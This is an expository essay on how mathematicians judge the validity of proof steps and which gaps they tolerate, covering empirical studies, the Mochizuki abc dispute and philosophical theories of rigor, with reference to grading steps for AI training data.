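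Mathematicians can disagree about whether even a single inference from a picture is valid. Hanna and Larvor describe a study in which Weber and Mejía-Ramos asked professors about inferences from graphs in undergraduate analysis. Suppose someone looks at the graph of x − sin x and infers that the function always increases. This inference depends on how precise the drawing is, because a slightly different function could have a graph that looks the same. Very few professors would accept such an inference. But suppose the person already knows that the function always increases, and uses the graph only to conclude that it crosses zero just once. A small distortion of the drawing wouldn't affect this conclusion, and a little more than half of the professors accepted inferences of this kind.

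### Why the two experiments differ

Mathematicians disagreed about the calculus argument even though it used no picture or computer, whereas Weber and Czocher found agreement on textbook proofs. One difference is that the textbook proofs were meant to be typical, while the calculus argument seems to have taken an unusual route to a familiar result. A reader who has seen a proof many times knows the reasons for its steps even if the page omits them.

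The size of the gaps in a proof may also affect how often mathematicians disagree. Textbook proofs leave things out too, but their intended readers can usually fill the gaps at once. Justifying the exchange of a limit and an integral, by contrast, takes a theorem with its own conditions. Some mathematicians will consider that theorem too well known to mention, while others will see applying it as the whole difficulty of the problem.

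The judges may also have imagined different settings. Weber and Czocher found that mathematicians tolerate a gap less in a proof meant to establish a new result than in one meant for recreation in an expository journal, and that they care whether the intended reader could fill the gap. Greiffenhagen, in *Social Studies of Science*, distinguishes between reading to appraise a paper, as a referee does, and reading to find something useful for one's own research. A mathematician reading as a referee and one reading for ideas can reach opposite verdicts on the same lines even if they agree on all the mathematics.

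These explanations are plausible, but the two experiments differed in several ways, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed. The earlier result for "the real thing" is also still hard to explain, because two research mathematicians had picked it as a clear case of a valid proof in elementary number theory, yet 6 of 20 colleagues didn't accept it. The consensus on typical proofs probably depends on which proofs a researcher picks as typical.

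### Marking students' proofs

A mark out of ten gives graders more room to differ than a choice between valid and invalid. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) had four professors score seven proofs of elementary theorems out of ten. Undergraduates wrote most or all of the proofs. For at least four of the seven, the highest and lowest scores were 3 or more points apart.

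The professors agreed that a well-written proof is logically correct, clear and fluent, and shows that the student understood it. They all gave little weight to layout, grammar and punctuation. Their scores varied because they had to decide how serious an error was and what thinking had produced it. Two professors whose scores differed by 3 points could therefore have seen the same mistake and agreed about whether the proof was valid, but disagreed about whether the student had slipped or misunderstood.

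Graders who judge the writer's understanding as well as the text may react differently to the same text depending on who wrote it. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, interviewed nine mathematicians at one American university about this. They used three propositions, each with a complete proof and a shortened one. One proposition was that there are 100 consecutive integers with no prime among them. The complete proof takes the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101, where 101! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 101. Each number 101! + j is divisible by j, because j divides both terms, so none of them is prime. The shortened proofs left out pieces such as the definition of a new variable, but all nine mathematicians could follow them.

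The interviewers first said that a colleague had presented the shortened proofs in a lecture. The mathematicians generally thought the proofs were good, and five said the gaps weren't much of a problem. Some saw a benefit in the gaps, since students would have to work out the missing reasons. One admitted to assuming, while reading, that the proof would be "correct and good". The interviewers then said that a student had written the same proofs, and most of the mathematicians became more critical.

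They didn't all become equally strict. One wasn't bothered by a jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", because she thought nobody would write it without understanding it. She would presumably give the benefit of the doubt to both students who omitted the reason in step 3 of the odd-number proof, including the one who had guessed. Another wanted "crystal-clear arguments" in an introductory proof course, but accepted serious gaps in a senior course as long as the student had the right idea. Three of the nine would forgive more in an exam than in homework. One said "I can do that, but you can't" about the difference between her lectures and her students' work.

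The interviews are good evidence of how mathematicians explain their standards, but weaker evidence of how much authorship changes a verdict. Everyone saw the colleague's version first and could see that the student's version differed only in its author. The interviewers also asked the mathematicians to comment on the quality of the colleague's teaching but to mark the student's proof, and being asked for a mark might make anyone look harder for faults.

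Weber and colleagues describe an experiment without this problem, in which Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 190 mathematicians to rate how persuasive an argument was, from 0 to 100. They told a randomly chosen half that it came from a textbook by the famous mathematician J. E. Littlewood. This half rated it more than 17 points higher on average. The argument was not a proof, and when the researchers used deductive proofs instead, the author's name made no difference, possibly because the proofs were too simple to leave room for doubt. In a survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% agreed that they were often very confident in a submitted proof because they trusted its author, and 41% disagreed.

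The evidence that authorship affects verdicts is therefore strongest for arguments that readers must partly take on trust. An AI model is neither a colleague nor a student, so a grader has to decide how much to trust it. Under the prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, the grader assumes that a model can't derive a step it skipped, as if the model were a beginner in an introductory proof course.

### Agreement about the definition, disagreement about the example

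Davies, Alcock and Jones found little sign that mathematicians disagree about particular proofs because they have different ideas of what a proof is. They asked 130 undergraduates and 45 mathematicians to explain, in 40 words or fewer, what mathematicians mean by proof. Another 29 mathematicians then compared the explanations two at a time and chose the better one, and the researchers used these choices to rank all 175.

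To measure agreement, they repeatedly split the judges at random into two groups and built a ranking from each group's choices. The typical correlation between the two rankings was 0.68, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For ten judges who had not studied mathematics beyond the age of 16, it was 0.39, so the mathematicians were evidently responding to more than good prose. The researchers concluded that mathematicians broadly agree on what people should say about proof. That is compatible with a 27–73 split over one argument, because two people can agree that every step must follow from earlier ones and still disagree about whether a particular step does.

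In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked about qualities other than validity. They showed 112 mathematicians a proof that any finite set of points in the plane, not all on one line, has a line through exactly two of them. The proof came from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of proofs famous for their elegance. The participants rated how well each of 20 adjectives described the proof, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility.

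The scores varied widely on all four. About 60% of the mathematicians rated the proof below the midpoint for aesthetics, despite its source. The precision score, which combined "careful", "meticulous", "precise" and "rigorous", is the most relevant to grading. A statistical analysis sorted the participants into three groups. One group of 51 people rated the proof high on precision, and the other two, with 61 people in total, rated it low. Neither field nor career stage predicted the ratings. One possible reason for the split is that the proof depends on one distance being smaller than another, but asserts this next to a drawing without calculating either distance.

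Mathematicians agree more when they compare proofs than when they rate one alone, at least on some qualities. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of the same proposition, and found extremely high agreement about which explained more. Inglis and Aberdein used different proofs and asked about a different quality, so the method may not account for the whole difference in agreement. But the results fit the idea that mathematicians can rank proofs fairly consistently while setting different pass marks. A label of correct or incorrect records only whether a step met the pass mark.

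### Missed errors, missing reasons and disputed methods

Graders can disagree about a proof because one of them missed an error, or because they differ on how much the writer must spell out or which methods a proof may use. These causes need different remedies, and careful grading reliably helps only with missed errors.

Mathematicians miss errors in proofs. Weber and colleagues cite a 1972 estimate that half of all published proofs contain an error, although referees had presumably read most of them. More time, a second reader or a reference solution can help a grader find a false step. Discussion can help too, but it may produce agreement for the wrong reason. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) lists differences in competence as one cause of disagreement over proofs, and points out that a novice often won't argue hard against a senior mathematician. If a professor grading with two students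 misses an error, the students could go along with the professor's judgment.

If graders disagree about how much detail a proof must include, reading more carefully won't settle it and could make the disagreement worse, since careful readers notice more gaps. A written rule can help by specifying the intended reader and the longest acceptable repair, such as OPV's limit of two or three sentences. Even in research, mathematicians can agree that a theorem is true but disagree about whether its author has written enough. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) discusses Shing-Tung Yau's complaint that Grigori Perelman's preprints contained substantial gaps. Yau accepted Perelman's strategy and held that other mathematicians had since filled the gaps, so the dispute was mainly about how much credit those mathematicians deserved.

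The disagreements over visual and computer-assisted proofs in Weber and Czocher's experiment were about method. A mathematician who rejects all proofs by picture won't accept one after a second reading, however clear the picture is. Someone who writes grading instructions can allow or forbid a method. Graders will then give consistent labels, but mathematicians who disagree with the rule will still consider some labels wrong.

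Disagreement about the calculus argument probably came from both missed errors and different standards for gaps, and a simple vote can't separate the two. If a team had drawn three of the 109 mathematicians at random and used the majority verdict as the label, all three would have agreed only about 41% of the time, and about 17% of such panels would have accepted the argument. A larger panel would reject it more reliably, but the label still wouldn't show whether the people in the minority had overlooked a fault or had seen it and judged it acceptable. To find out, a team has to show the accepters an objection and ask them again, as Inglis and colleagues did.

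## Which gaps do mathematicians accept in a proof?

Most proofs leave out steps, and mathematicians usually consider these gaps harmless. In 2003 the philosopher Don Fallis classified gaps by what the writer had done before leaving a step out, and *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* summarises his scheme. Some gaps are deliberate, and others are mistakes the writer didn't notice.

### Fallis's types of gap

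To prove that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3, a writer might show that 8 and 3 both divide p² − 1 and then write "so 24 divides p² − 1". This follows because 8 and 3 have no common factor, but the writer doesn't state that reason.

A writer who checked the condition and thought it too obvious to mention has left an enthymematic gap. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise.) A writer who knew the inference needed some condition but trusted that it held without checking has left an untraversed gap. A writer who believed that any number divisible by a and by b is also divisible by ab has left an inferential gap. The solver who argued that 8 divides n² − 1 because 4 and 2 do relied on the same false rule. An inferential gap is always a mistake because the conclusion doesn't follow in the way the writer thought, even if it follows in some other way.

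In the extreme case, which Fallis calls a universally untraversed gap, no mathematician has checked the missing part. For example, a long proof might leave a page of routine algebra to the reader, and every reader might assume that it works.

All of these writers produce the same sentence about 24, just as the two students handed in the same step 3. The grader must guess which writer it came from or grade on something she can see, such as how hard the gap is to fill. A teacher or journal referee can ask the writer to explain, but someone labelling a stored solution usually can't. The best remaining evidence is the rest of the writer's work, because anyone who believes the false rule will eventually use it where it fails.

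Expert readers can misjudge a gap too. In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a proof about number systems made by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions. He showed that exactly nine of them have whole numbers that factor uniquely, a property called class number one. Mathematicians presumed that his proof had inherited an inferential gap from earlier work, and others proved the theorem independently. One of them later re-examined Heegner's proof and found "only a very minor gap".

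### What referees check

For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers. She found that refereeing limits the number of certain intentional gaps in published proofs. Universally untraversed gaps still get through, but she describes them as "quite innocent", though "not necessarily few".

An earlier article by Andersen, from 2017, describes how seven mathematicians referee papers. D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* quotes its findings. Referees usually begin with the outline of the proof and compare each intermediate result with what they already know. If the result is plausible and tools of this kind could prove it, they usually take the details on trust. They read line by line only where something surprises them or looks suspicious. Andersen concluded that published proofs often contain minor errors but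 apparently few critical ones.

Seven interviews can't establish an error rate, but other evidence also suggests that referees read selectively. In a survey that D'Alessandro cites, journal editors rated judging a paper's novelty as more important for referees than checking its correctness. About half said referees should check some of the arguments in detail, but not necessarily all. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson believes the typical referee reads the introduction and the statements of the results but only glances at the proofs.

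This way of reading works for a referee with little time, because a false result often looks odd to an expert. It works less well for a step grader, because if training rewards a model for steps that graders accept, the remaining errors may be the ones that look ordinary.

The details that mathematicians omit are typically tedious to write out and easy for a fellow expert to reconstruct. D'Alessandro calls such gaps benign. He says that filling one may take considerable effort, but the reader can see what is missing and needs little creativity to supply it. OpenAI's 30-second rule goes by time instead, so a PRM800K labeler would have to mark a step Bad for skipping a page of routine algebra, even though that gap can be benign.

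### What a field treats as known

A reader can reconstruct a missing reason only if she knows the subject. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston recalls how he learned what he could leave out of a proof. As a graduate student, he noticed which facts the papers in his field quoted without proof, and then quoted them too. Some had no known written source, which made him suspicious at first, but when he asked about a fact, people could explain it or refer him to someone who could. They also knew that some published theorems were false.

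A writer has to spell out more of a proof for a wider audience. According to Thurston, one specialist can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to another in minutes, but the same proof takes an hour in a talk to the subfield and 15 or 20 pages in a paper. Readers who lack the background need even more detail. Thurston's notes on his own work in geometry drew on areas that few topologists knew. Readers typically told him that the notes were inspiring but that their seminar had spent three weeks on the details of one section.

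Thurston thought people are poor at checking whether a proof is formally correct but good at detecting its weak points. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its main ideas, long before they could check the details. Thurston didn't know it when he submitted the essay in October 1993, but the proof had a serious gap, which Wiles repaired in 1994 with Richard Taylor's help. The experts were right about the theorem and the overall strategy, even though one part of the argument didn't work.

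Grading rules that refer to a "competent reader" therefore leave it unclear whether many gaps are acceptable, unless they specify what that reader has studied. Analysts know the theorem that justifies exchanging the limit and the integral in the calculus argument, but a first-year student may never have seen it.

### The dispute over Corollary 3.12

Experts sometimes read a step carefully, discuss it with its author and still disagree about whether it has a gap. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, which he said proved the abc conjecture.

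The conjecture is about equations a + b = c in positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is much larger than c, as in 15 + 28 = 43, where d is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 43 = 9030. But d can be smaller than c, as in 1 + 63 = 64, where d is 2 × 3 × 7 = 42. The conjecture states that for any ε > 0, only finitely many of these equations have c > d^(1+ε).

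Mochizuki's papers introduce a large system of new concepts, which he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Corollary 3.12 of the third paper connects this system to more familiar mathematics, and the fourth paper derives the conjecture from that corollary. The disputed step derives the corollary from the preceding result, Theorem 3.11.

Mochizuki (2026) gives a simplified picture of the argument in *On the Formalization of IUT*. The argument joins two copies of a number system by a map that sends x to xᴺ. The map preserves multiplication, because (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. It also multiplies the height, a measure of size, by N. The theory is supposed to show that the height nevertheless stays the same, apart from a small error. If h is the height and e is the error, then Nh ≤ h + e, so h ≤ e/(N − 1). The proof needs this upper limit on h. The argument works only if one can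 legitimately compare Nh and h within a single number system.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal that year, and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the corollary with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix then wrote a simplified version of the argument and concluded that the identifications it needs are inconsistent. They thought small changes couldn't fix the proof. Mochizuki agreed that the simplified theory was absurd but said it wasn't his. He said they had wrongly assumed a simple scaling relationship between different copies of the real numbers.

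*Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* explains that Scholze argued that there was an inferential gap. Mochizuki denies this and calls the logic of the theory "rather simple". Scholze and Stix had acknowledged that their simplifications might be said to remove the interesting mathematics. So the two sides have to agree on what argument the text contains before they can settle whether the step is valid.

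Peer review didn't settle the dispute either. *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, the journal of Mochizuki's institute, accepted the papers in 2020 and printed them in 2021. Mochizuki is its editor-in-chief, but a special committee that excluded him handled the submission. The published proof of the corollary was broadly unchanged. Scholze wrote in one of the two main review journals that it was not a proof. The other journal's reviewer, an ally of Mochizuki's, didn't mention the objection. The number theorist Frank Calegari had warned in 2017 of a situation in which "ABC is a theorem in Kyoto but a conjecture everywhere else". nLab, an online mathematics reference, lists the corollary as a conjecture.

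Joshi (2025) takes an intermediate position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He finds that an earlier theorem Mochizuki relied on doesn't provide a way to exhibit the many distinct structures that Mochizuki's theory needs. Joshi says that his own, more general theory includes Mochizuki's as a special case.

Since 2024 an international team that includes Hoshi has been trying to settle the question with Lean, a proof assistant. In March 2026, team members reported in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that they kept returning to one point in the theory, which they could now state precisely enough to formalise but couldn't get past. They weren't ready to say whether the fault lay in the proof or in their own understanding. Hoshi, whose job was to explain the theory to the others, said that many of them still felt there was "some insurmountable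 wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. Another member, Kiran Kedlaya, said that the inconsistency Scholze and Stix reported had come from a miscommunication, but he still regarded the status of the theory as unresolved.

A month later, Mochizuki announced that his own group had written Lean code for the last part of the disputed step, though only in skeletal form and not yet ready for release. To write it, he divided the step in two at an intermediate result he calls "3.11.5", which doesn't appear in the original papers.

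The international team's interim report, *Project LANA* (2026), followed in July. The technology writer 鹭羽 still described the dispute as unsettled in December, in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界* (2026).

The conjecture may be settled separately. On December 7, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had proved it with extensive help from the company's AI, Claude (Raw Story, *'The world will never be the same'*, 2026). The release included 41 Lean files that state results but have placeholders instead of proofs (Hunt, *Levent Alpöge*, 2026). Even a complete proof wouldn't show that Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11 unless it used the same argument.

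### Transferability and fixability

Three months after Mochizuki posted his papers, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) that an argument becomes a proof only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's responsibility.

Philosophers have proposed a more exact test, which is whether a proof is transferable, meaning that a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem using only the text and what she already knows. Easwaran introduced the idea in 2009 to explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs, even very reliable ones. One such proof tests whether a large number is prime using randomly chosen numbers. A composite number passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so the chance that it passes 50 rounds is less than one in 10³⁰. But a reader can't tell from the page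 that the choices were random, so she has to trust the author. A proof with benign gaps is still transferable, because the expert can fill them from her own knowledge.

Transferability depends on who counts as a typical expert. As D'Alessandro notes, this is hard to decide in a field with very few members. Mochizuki has convinced a small circle of mathematicians who have studied his theory, but not most mathematicians outside that circle. Whether his proof counts as transferable could depend on which group the expert comes from.

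Habgood-Coote and Tanswell observe that mathematicians also accept some proofs that contain real mistakes, provided the proofs are fixable, meaning that experts can correct the mistakes without significant new mathematics. Their main example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Mathematicians have spent decades finding and repairing errors in its enormous proof and are far from finished, but they still treat the result as a theorem.

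D'Alessandro argues that the two tests conflict. He calls a proof broken if it has an error that makes the argument fail as written and that a typical expert couldn't repair at once. Suppose mathematicians accept a broken proof because it is fixable. Its readers have to find the error and work out a repair, so the text and what they already know aren't enough to convince them. The proof is therefore acceptable but not transferable, which contradicts the requirement that every acceptable proof be transferable.

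D'Alessandro argues that a broken proof can be fixable even when the repair takes creativity, because people can use existing techniques creatively. This is his answer to the objection that a creative repair amounts to new mathematics. A likely example is Camille Jordan's nineteenth-century proof that a closed curve which doesn't cross itself divides the plane into exactly two parts. Mathematicians thought for a time that the proof was hopeless, but many now consider its flaws modest and repairable. D'Alessandro admits that the line between a clever repair and significant new mathematics isn't always clear.

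The evidence about refereeing suggests that mathematicians sometimes knowingly accept broken proofs. So does the reception of Perelman's preprints on the Poincaré conjecture. The preprints contained incorrect statements as well as the gaps that Yau complained about, but mathematicians who checked them in detail found no problem that Perelman's own methods couldn't correct, and he received credit for the proof.

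A reader can usually see what a benign gap leaves out, but she may overlook a mistake, as the author did. This difference counts against another possible defense of transferability, that a fixable mistake is like a benign gap because the reader has to supply something in both cases. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell suggest asking whether a community of experts, rather than one person, could become convinced. This helps with the classification theorem, whose proof is too long for anyone to check alone. D'Alessandro points out that it doesn't help with mistakes, which stay in the text however many people read it.

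He concludes that an acceptable proof only has to be corrigible, not transferable. A corrigible proof is correct in outline, and experts can fix whatever is wrong with it. Work that experts can fix may still fail the first condition. For example, a calculus student might half-remember a textbook proof of the intermediate value theorem and write a few confused lines that resemble it. Any teacher could repair them without new mathematics, but they aren't an acceptable proof because the student has no workable plan.

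D'Alessandro's argument is convincing about what mathematicians publish, cite and give credit for, but those are decisions about a whole proof and its author. A step grader has to judge individual lines, and a mathematician can credit Perelman with the theorem while still saying that a particular line in his papers is false.

### Applying the tests to single steps

Under a transferability rule, a grader would pass a step if the intended reader could confirm it from the solution and her own knowledge, without searching for an idea. The sentence about 24 passes for almost any mathematician. An omitted calculation also passes, even a long one, if it is routine and the reader can see how to do it. A step that depends on an unstated trick fails, even if the trick is short enough that OPV's annotators would have accepted the step.

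Under this rule, the grader must also decide how to treat a bad reason for a true claim. "n² − 1 is divisible by 4 and by 2, so it is divisible by 8" will not mislead an expert, who knows that the claim is true for another reason. The step passes if the grader asks whether the expert can become convinced of the claim, but fails if she asks whether the stated reason supports it. Only the second question is useful for assessing the solver's reasoning.

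A fixability rule would pass this step because the repair is immediate, but it would also pass nearly everything else. Competition problems have known solutions, so an expert can repair any failed attempt without new mathematics by replacing it with a solution that works. The rule is useful only if it limits how much of the attempt the expert may replace, roughly as OPV does with its limit of two or three sentences.

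Corrigibility avoids this problem by requiring a workable plan, but a plan belongs to the whole solution. Each of the calculus student's lines might be repairable on its own, and a grader would have to read them together to see that they don't form an argument. A grader could grade the plan separately and apply a stricter rule to the steps.

D'Alessandro defends research mathematicians' tolerance of gaps partly because others will reread, rewrite and correct any result that turns out to be important. Stricter refereeing would slow publication and prevent few lasting errors. Step labels don't get this later review, and most go straight into training a model. If a grader passes a broken step because someone could fix it later, the model learns from the broken version.

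## What makes an informal step correct?

Under a transferability rule, a grader passes a step if the intended reader could confirm it, but the rule doesn't specify what that reader would be confirming. Philosophers of mathematics have several theories about this. Most concern whole proofs, but one can turn each into a rule for single steps and test it on step 3 of the odd-number proof, which goes from n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) to divisibility by 8 without giving a reason. The invalid version of the step, which infers divisibility by 8 from divisibility by 4 and by 2, is a second test case.

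### Steps as abbreviated derivations

A formal derivation is a list of formulas in an artificial language. Each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list, so a computer can check the derivation without knowing what the symbols mean. Hardly anyone writes proofs this way. In 1986 the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane held that a proof is still rigorous if it has enough detail "to make possible a routine translation" into a derivation from the axioms of set theory. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls this the standard view and says it is almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians.

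In an earlier paper, *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* (2014), Hamami considered three readings of this standard. On the most literal reading, a step is correct only when the solver has written out the derivation. Step 3 then fails, but so does nearly every step in every published proof.

Suppose instead that a step is correct whenever a derivation of its conclusion exists. Step 3 now passes, but so does a one-line "proof" of the prime number theorem, a deep result about how often primes occur, because researchers have derived that theorem from the axioms with a proof assistant. The invalid argument from 4 and 2 also passes, because its conclusion is true for every odd n and can be derived without the solver's reason.

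On the remaining reading, the derivation must be routine to produce. Hamami concluded in 2014 that this left the standard underdetermined. Nobody had said what "routine" meant, and people who translate proofs for proof assistants rarely find the work routine.

### Judging a step without writing the derivation

Hamami's 2019 paper gives a definition based partly on Mac Lane's 1934 doctoral thesis. Mac Lane listed about twenty common moves in proofs, such as substituting a definition or applying an earlier theorem to a special case. Each move stands for a fixed combination of elementary logical rules.

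In Hamami's model, a student starts with some axioms and basic logic. Whenever she proves something, she can add it to her knowledge and reuse the whole pattern of argument as a new rule. Once she has proved that a number is even if its square is even, she can go from "a² is even" to "a is even" in one step.

A trained reader who meets a step she doesn't recognise breaks it into smaller inferences until each is an instance of a rule she has. For step 3 she might think:

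1. One of the consecutive integers k and k + 1 is even.
2. So k(k + 1) = 2m for some integer m.
3. So 4k(k + 1) = 8m, which 8 divides.

She has to find these inferences by methods that her colleagues also know, and in a "reasonable amount of time". A lemma that would take days to prove is too big to leave out. Step 3 easily meets both conditions. OpenAI's 30-second limit is similar to the second condition but specifies the time.

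In this model, the reader's approval guarantees that a derivation exists, even though she never thinks about one, because she built each of her rules from earlier ones. Repeatedly replacing every rule with the argument behind it would leave only the starting axioms and basic logic, which proof assistants can handle.

The guarantee holds only if mathematicians read this way. Hamami accepts that their doing so is an empirical claim and hard to establish. Some evidence counts against it. The mathematicians Weber watched sometimes tested a line on examples. Tatton-Brown (2020), in *Rigour and proof*, points out that anyone familiar with topology can see that the surfaces of a sphere and a cube are topologically the same, but would need a while to write a proof. Tatton-Brown also doubts that any list of rules could cover the new kinds of inference that mathematicians keep inventing.

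Hamami's definition also has trouble with the invalid argument. He treats checking a step as proving that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. A reader can prove this for the argument from 4 and 2 by noticing that k(k + 1) is even, so the step passes unless the grader also requires the solver's own reason to justify the conclusion.

### Do derivations explain why mathematicians accept a step?

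In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed that an informal proof indicates a derivation but does not abbreviate one. He thought this explained why mathematicians agree so readily about proofs that no machine could check as written. In *Interpreting Naproche*, Carl and Koepke support his view with software that turns simple proofs in ordinary prose into derivations. Their system shows that the wording of a simple proof can be enough to find a derivation, though not that human readers depend on one.

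Azzouni later gave up the idea. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* recounts that he kept finding himself committed to the claim that mathematicians recognise patterns of symbols in derivations nobody has written. His critic Yehuda Rav held that readers accept a step because of what its terms mean. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* argues that unwritten derivations can't add any confidence, since for many theorems nobody knows whether a derivation of manageable length exists.

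Fenner Tanswell raised a different problem in 2015. One informal proof can correspond to many derivations. For example, a derivation for step 3 could show that k(k + 1) is even by treating odd and even k separately, by using induction, or by using the fact that 1 + 2 + … + k, a whole number, equals k(k + 1)/2. The last two methods need an extra line for negative k. If a derivation makes the step correct, which derivation is it, and what prevents the step from also corresponding to a faulty one?

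Hamami replies that a step corresponds to whichever derivations a routine translation would produce, and that translating a correctly judged step always gives a correct derivation. This seems right about correctness, because one correct derivation is enough. But the grader still can't tell which of the three reasons the solver had in mind, if any.

Another objection to the standard view is historical. For over two thousand years, geometers accepted inferences that Euclid drew from diagrams and generally regarded his work as a model of rigor. Today many people consider those inferences gaps. In his 2014 paper, Hamami argued that derivations are a fixed reference point and so can't explain how the criterion for rigor changed. A defender can limit the view to modern mathematics, as Hamami did five years later when he described derivation as the contemporary ideal of proof. In that case, Euclid's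 readers had a different criterion, and the view doesn't cover whether they applied it well.

Larvor (2016), in *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical knowledge*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on history or psychology. Suppose an informal proof of a theorem shows only that a derivation of the theorem exists. The existence of a derivation is itself a mathematical claim, so the informal proof has to establish it rigorously. If that takes another derivation, there is a regress. If it doesn't, informal proofs can establish mathematical claims on their own, and it's hard to see why the original theorem should be an exception.

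Hamami answers that a reader can accept a proof without first establishing that a derivation exists. The reader judges the proof by ordinary means, and the existence of a derivation follows. This avoids the regress, but it means that the reader doesn't use derivations to judge the proof. A grader who adopts the standard view still needs something else to check in the written proof.

### Steps as actions with limits

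Larvor (2011), in *How to think about informal proofs*, suggests looking at what the solver does. He thinks the validity of an informal inference depends on its content as well as its logical form. Drawing an inference is an action, and mathematicians act on diagrams, equations and imagined objects as well as on sentences. For instance, to show that the order of tying two knots in a string doesn't matter, one can pull the first knot tight, slide it through the second while the second is still loose, and see it come out on the other side.

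Each kind of action has controls, which are conditions for using it safely. "Do not divide by zero" is a simple one. The solver who divided x² + x = 0 by x remembered this control for that line but forgot it by the end.

A grader using this account would identify the action in a step and check its controls. This works well on the invalid argument, where the solver multiplied two divisors without checking that they had no common factor. In step 3, the control is that k must be an integer. If k were 1/2, n would be 2 and n² − 1 would still equal 4k(k + 1), but both sides would be 3. The formula in step 2 is the same whether or not k is an integer, so a grader who looked only at the formula would not notice if this control failed.

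The professors who judged inferences from graphs seem to have applied this kind of control when they asked how much depended on the precision of the drawing.

Hamami thinks the standard view can accommodate content, because many of the rules his reader uses apply only to certain objects, such as natural numbers. In ordinary algebra, his rules and Larvor's controls probably allow the same steps. They are more likely to differ on the knots, where a derivation would replace the act of sliding one knot through another with statements about it.

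Larvor admits that his account allows no general test of validity, because nobody can list the controls for actions that mathematicians haven't invented yet. A team could write such a list for school algebra, but its graders would have to use their own judgment when a solver tried something new.

### Steps that someone could prove in more detail

Tatton-Brown's own account starts from how people learn to judge proofs. New students read and write extremely detailed proofs. For example, a textbook proof that the square of any nonzero number is positive treats positive and negative numbers separately and cites almost every property it uses. Later proofs leave out more, and a student who doubts a line can check it by proving it at the level of detail she has already mastered. Tatton-Brown names some of these levels, from "week 2" through "term 2" and "year 2" to terse research articles.

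A step at any level is rigorous only if someone could prove it in noticeably more detail. The basic axioms are exempt. The condition explains what was wrong with a calculation by Jacob Bernoulli, who subtracted one infinite series from another:

1 = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) − (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …) = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + …

The answer is right, but both series in brackets grow without limit, so adding more detail would not justify the subtraction. A modern proof instead adds the first n terms on the right to get 1 − 1/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows.

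In this account, every rigorous proof has a derivation because its steps can be expanded until only basic logic and axioms remain. Tatton-Brown and Mac Lane therefore agree that rigorous proofs have derivations, but Tatton-Brown treats this as a consequence of rigor, not its definition.

To use this account as a grading rule, a team has to choose a level. Step 3 fails at week 2, where a proof would state that k(k + 1) is even, but it passes easily at year 2. Tatton-Brown defines the levels by pointing to passages in textbooks. A grading team could do the same, and a few dozen sample steps would probably guide its graders better than the phrase "competent reader".

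Tatton-Brown doesn't think there is an exact point at which a step becomes too compressed to be valid. If one mathematician finds a lemma rigorous and another finds it too sketchy, neither has to be wrong. They can settle the matter by asking for more detail until an error appears or the doubts disappear. Many disputes do go this way, but the one over Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12 has lasted for years, even though Scholze and Stix went to Kyoto to ask for more detail. Tatton-Brown concedes there may be more to say about how real disputes go.

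### Steps as ways of getting a justification

The logician Dag Prawitz defines an inference as an act. Someone who has grounds, or justifications, for the premises performs an operation on those grounds to get a ground for the conclusion. To infer "p and q", she combines her ground for p with her ground for q. The inference is valid if the operation does produce a ground for the conclusion.

Hamami's 2014 paper applied this to mathematics and let each mathematical community decide what counts as a ground. Euclid's diagrams provided grounds in his time but don't now. A gap is then a failure to draw a valid inference, and Hamami matched Fallis's types of gap to different kinds of failure.

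The student who saw that k(k + 1) is even but left it out performed a good operation and failed only to communicate it. The student who guessed the 8 performed no operation. The solver who argued from 4 and 2 performed one but was mistaken about what it established. Prawitz's definition handles this third case better than the standard view does, because it treats the operation as part of the inference, so a true conclusion can't make up for a faulty operation.

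The verdict on step 3, however, depends on whether the solver performed an operation without writing it down, which the grader can't see. When the solver is a language model, it isn't clear what would count as performing an unwritten operation.

### A skeptic who may ask why

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes treats a proof as a dialogue. A prover tries to establish the conclusion, and a skeptic who has granted the premises may ask why a step follows or offer a counterexample. The two also cooperate, since the prover tries to be clear and the skeptic doesn't object just to be difficult. Someone writing a proof has to anticipate the skeptic's questions.

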